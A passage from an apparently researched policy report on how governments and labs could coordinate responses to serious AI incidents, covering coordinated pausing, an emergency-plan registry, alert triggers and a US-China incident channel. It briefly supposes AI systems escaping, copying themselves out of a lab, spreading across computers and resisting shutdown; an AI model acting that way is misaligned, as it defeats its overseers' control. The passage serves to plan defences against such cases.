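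| Crisis | Shared harm | Existing institutions | Clear cause | Authority to act | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Banks failed in all major economies | Central banks, finance ministries, the G20 | Yes | Strong | Stricter capital rules for banks and a new international oversight board |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Widespread but random | A new national cyber centre in Britain, but no international body in charge | Yes, a known software flaw | Strong within Britain | British reforms, but few international ones |
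| Covid-19 | Worldwide, but governments blamed one another | A weakened World Health Organization | Disputed | Weak | Little lasting machinery for the next pandemic |
| Attack on Hugging Face, 2026 | Fell on a few companies | Few | Fairly clear once OpenAI and METR had reported | Governments had it but mostly held back | A voluntary accord among American companies |

The attack on Hugging Face met one of the four conditions reasonably well, and the collective response was weak, as the paper would suggest. But this was easy to predict, because most incidents of that size produce no international agreement.

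Three cases are also too few to show which conditions matter, especially as the paper derived them from the same cases. Chernobyl fits the conditions poorly, because the fallout hardly touched the United States and the experts' first account of the cause was partly wrong. But the IAEA already existed. An existing institution may be enough to secure promises that require little, while more demanding promises may need the other conditions too.

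Wilkinson and colleagues recommend "off-the-shelf" AI treaties, which governments would draft now and adopt when a crisis makes them willing. One precedent is an American-led draft on phasing down HFCs, a group of refrigerants that warm the climate. It was ready years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol in 2016. An off-the-shelf AI treaty would have a fixed core and optional parts for different emergencies, and existing bodies would enforce it.

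This would save drafting time, but the paper suggests leaving enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty until governments approve the treaty. These are the issues that keep actors out, so a government that had agreed on definitions and procedures could still spend the first week of an emergency arguing about who pays.

### How much time an incident leaves

Some past computer attacks left almost no time for decisions. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected about 90% of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes. WannaCry, which encrypted files and demanded a ransom, reached more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. A security researcher stopped it that evening by registering a web address. This was a best-shot success, meaning that one actor's effort was enough, so it required no agreement among states.

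Suppose an escaped AI system doubles the number of computers it controls every six hours. If governments take one day to agree on a response, the system will control 16 times as many computers as when they started. If they take three days, it will control about 4,100 times as many, unless it runs out of suitable machines first. A system that doubled once a week would grow by only about a third in those three days, so the case for agreeing in advance depends heavily on how fast such a system would spread, which nobody knows.

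Gruetzemacher thinks some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. The circuit breakers he recommends for accidents would work automatically, and labs and governments could install them now with fairly little political difficulty. Measures against an AI system that resists are harder to automate, because they escalate step by step and need national-security authorisation. If copies of the system are running abroad, a government must also either get the other country's cooperation or be willing to violate its sovereignty.

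The attack on Hugging Face was slower, lasting several days, and OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier. That would have left time to consult other labs and governments if anyone had recognised the danger.

In December 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries met in London for a closed session on serious AI incidents at the Athens Roundtable conference. Recognising such incidents was a major concern. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, the organisers' report on the session, says that incidents come to light mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits. Investigators often can't tell which AI system was involved, how someone had modified it or where else it is running. The report also concludes that response capacity "exists on paper only" and that enforcement is largely absent.

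The Future Society's report suggests that for the most serious incidents, responding after detection may not work, however fast the detection is. This is informed opinion rather than measurement. The Future Society says the findings had notable support but not consensus, and the experts disagreed about whether incident management should be precautionary or purely reactive. Still, if labs and governments learn of an incident late, they have even less time to negotiate than its speed alone would allow.

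### Coordinated pausing, step by step

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett designed a scheme for agreeing in advance in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It starts from a dangerous capability, such as skill at hacking, that a lab discovers in a model, so it can work before any harm occurs:

1. Labs or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails the tests, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
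3. The other labs learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers study the capability, and the labs put precautions in place.
5. Each lab resumes once it meets agreed safety thresholds.

The third step distinguishes the scheme from an ordinary safety policy. A lab that reports a failure no longer has to let its rivals overtake it, so it has less reason to hide the result. But each lab also has to pause when another lab fails. Suppose five labs each have an independent 10% chance of failing a test in a given year. A lab that pauses only for its own failures has a 10% chance of pausing that year. Under the scheme, the chance is 41%. False alarms are also more disruptive, because each one stops all five labs.

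Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to get labs to pause: public pressure, a contract between the labs, a shared auditor or a legal requirement. Felstead compared the antitrust risks of all four. A contract carries the greatest legal risk, but the others have weaknesses too. A lab can ignore public pressure, a shared auditor is useful only if the labs trust it, and a law binds only labs in its jurisdiction.

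Telling rivals about a failed test can also be legally risky, because it may reveal a lab's plans. A shared auditor could reduce that risk by telling the other labs only which kind of work to stop, without naming the lab or describing its model. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring such pauses.

Since 2023, labs have adopted much of the scheme but not its central step, in which other labs pause related work when one lab does. The 16 companies that promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety policies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Each promise covered only the company's own models. OpenAI's slowdown of Astra in August 2026 was roughly what the scheme's second step requires, but no other lab is known to have paused related work in response.

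The dispute over cryptography came closer, because the government knew about both labs' findings and so acted somewhat like the shared auditor. But each lab was responding to its own discovery, so the episode does not show that a lab would stop because of a rival's discovery.

### The Scenario Response Registry, step by step

Mengesha's Scenario Response Registry, the permanent register of emergency plans described earlier, covers more kinds of actor and more kinds of response than coordinated pausing. It would work as a cycle:

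1. An independent technical panel, whose members rotate, chooses the scenarios. In one of Mengesha's examples, a model copies itself out of a lab but then fails to improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is.
2. The participants file their plans in a standard, dated form.
3. The authority that runs the registry compares the plans to find gaps and conflicts.
4. The participants rehearse. The panel then revises the scenarios in the light of these drills and of real incidents.

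The comparison in the third step may be the most useful part. A lab might expect a cloud provider to cut off a runaway model within an hour, while the provider plans to wait for a court order. Each plan looks sensible by itself, and without a registry the two organisations might discover the conflict only during an emergency.

Filing plans can also make actors more willing to join, even if the plans aren't binding. In the all-or-nothing game with five actors, joining is worthwhile only if there is more than a 50% chance that all four others will join. If a lab thinks each of them is 80% likely to join, that chance is 41%, so the lab stays out. If credible plans raise its estimate to 90% each, the chance becomes 66% and the lab joins. The same plans would not change the lab's decision in a prisoner's dilemma, because there it does better by staying out whatever the others do.

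Mengesha acknowledges that the registry could fail if its scenarios are too narrow, or if companies or officials influence the choice of scenarios to suit themselves. Labs might file impressive plans that they are unable or unwilling to carry out, and participants might treat a filed plan as sufficient preparation. To limit these problems, Mengesha proposes reviewing the design regularly and starting small, perhaps in one country or between the United States and Britain. A first version would need only some scenarios, willing participants, regular exercises and a body to review the plans.

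### When an actor refuses or breaks its word

The two designs differ most in how much they depend on everyone taking part.

| What an actor does | Under coordinated pausing | Under the registry |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to take part | It can overtake the labs that pause, unless a law compels it to stop too | The others see that it has no plan and can prepare for its absence |
| Hides a dangerous result | The others never learn that they should pause, unless an outsider runs the tests | Its trigger seems not to have occurred, so it escapes any penalty |
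| Fails to act when its trigger occurs | The others can resume, and a court may refuse to enforce an unlawful agreement | It may lose a bond and face stricter audits, but only afterwards |

A refusal does more damage to coordinated pausing than to a registry of plans, because a pause achieves less, and puts each lab at a greater disadvantage, when a serious rival keeps working. Many of the plans in a registry would be useful whatever other labs did. For example, a lab that has prepared to search its own systems for a runaway agent can do so even if its largest competitor has filed no plan.

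The registry achieves this partly by requiring less of participants. An actor can choose its own trigger and promise only to watch the situation. The authority could give such a plan a low score, but that would not stop a runaway system. Coordinated pausing requires labs to stop development, the sacrifice that matters most in a race, so they are more likely to refuse it.

Neither design works well against an actor that conceals what it has found. Outside testing is the best remedy for this in both designs, and embedded evaluators could do some of the testing. Both designs also fail to reach a lab whose government won't cooperate.

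Labs could use a registry to file conditional promises to pause. A regulator could then see which promises are compatible, but filing them probably would not remove the antitrust risk unless a law exempted them.

### What should trigger an international alert

Any arrangement made in advance needs a trigger, and someone has to be able to tell when it has occurred. The most detailed proposal is the flowchart by Gomez and colleagues. Gomez and Machado set out the order in which a responder would work through its eight criteria:

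1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Is the incident within scope? Military uses, for example, are not.
3. Does one of the immediate triggers apply (help with weapons of mass destruction, stolen model weights or loss of control)? If so, escalate at once.
4. Is this a single event or part of a pattern?
5. How severe is the harm, on a scale of five levels?
6. If the harm is below the threshold, do countries still need to work together to stop it spreading?
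7. Is any harm irreversible, with effects in other countries?
8. If there was no harm, did a near miss reveal a risk that other labs or countries share? If so, send an alert.

The immediate triggers are probably the easiest to agree on, because no one has to estimate damage during an emergency. Other triggers can be hard to apply quickly. One trigger in the EU's AI Act, for instance, is that an incident has broken legal duties meant to protect fundamental rights, and lawyers could debate that for months. Gomez and Machado suggest agreeing beforehand on a measurable substitute.

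Even a clear trigger is useless if the actor that must apply it lacks the data.

| Event | Who would probably notice first | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | The lab | Who has the copies and what they are doing with them |
| Loss of control | The lab, a cloud provider or a victim | Where else the system is running |
| Help with a biological weapon | The lab whose model helped | Whether the user is really building one |
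| Many small harms from several models | No single lab | How many similar cases the others have seen |
| A state's covert influence campaign | Intelligence agencies or journalists | Which models the state used |

To detect patterns of harm, labs would need common definitions, compatible records and agreements to share those records. But Gomez and Machado found that some state influence campaigns had left no sign in any developer's systems, so no amount of reporting by labs would have revealed them.

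In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff noticed early signs that could arguably have counted as a loss of control, but let the test continue. A trigger would have helped only if it had required staff to report those signs regardless of how serious they seemed.

### The incident channel between the United States and China

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House version uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese version uses "AI". The governments also created a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and planned its next session for November. They promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the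 US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Ruhl (2024) had called for a hotline between the United States and China more than two years earlier, in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*. The two countries had last held official talks on AI in May 2024, according to CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The agreement came two months after the attack on Hugging Face. That timing fits the argument that crises make old proposals more likely to be adopted, though neither statement gives the attack as a reason.

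The channel's scope is still vague. On 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said it would let the two sides alert each other directly to serious incidents. He expected the separate dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and keep humans in command. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that President Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

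Bessent wanted the United States and China to be able to warn each other quickly about incidents involving their own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

As of 17 November, nobody had said publicly how serious an incident had to be to trigger an alert, who would answer it or what would happen next. Trump and Xi met again at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen, which began the next day.

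After that meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports this as one of the trip's main achievements and also gives Bessent's view that American labs must keep their lead. That same week, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Neither government is publicly known to have used the incident channel by early December, and it is unclear whether the dialogue's November session took place.

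The channel resembles a looser form of the Chernobyl convention on notification. That convention lists what a state must report, but the two governments have published no such list for AI. They have also announced nothing like the Chernobyl convention on assistance, so a country that received an alert would have no agreed way to offer help or ask for it.

A government may also decline to answer when a channel exists. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The hotline between Washington and Moscow has a better record. The two governments agreed to set it up in 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and their leaders used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to avoid misreading each other's naval movements.

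In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend regular meetings with a narrow agenda, so that officials have a working relationship before they need it. Their model is a US-Chinese agreement on military safety at sea. A weakness of that precedent is that China cancelled a round of talks under it in 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they would have an early chance to decide who answers messages on the channel and what counts as an incident.
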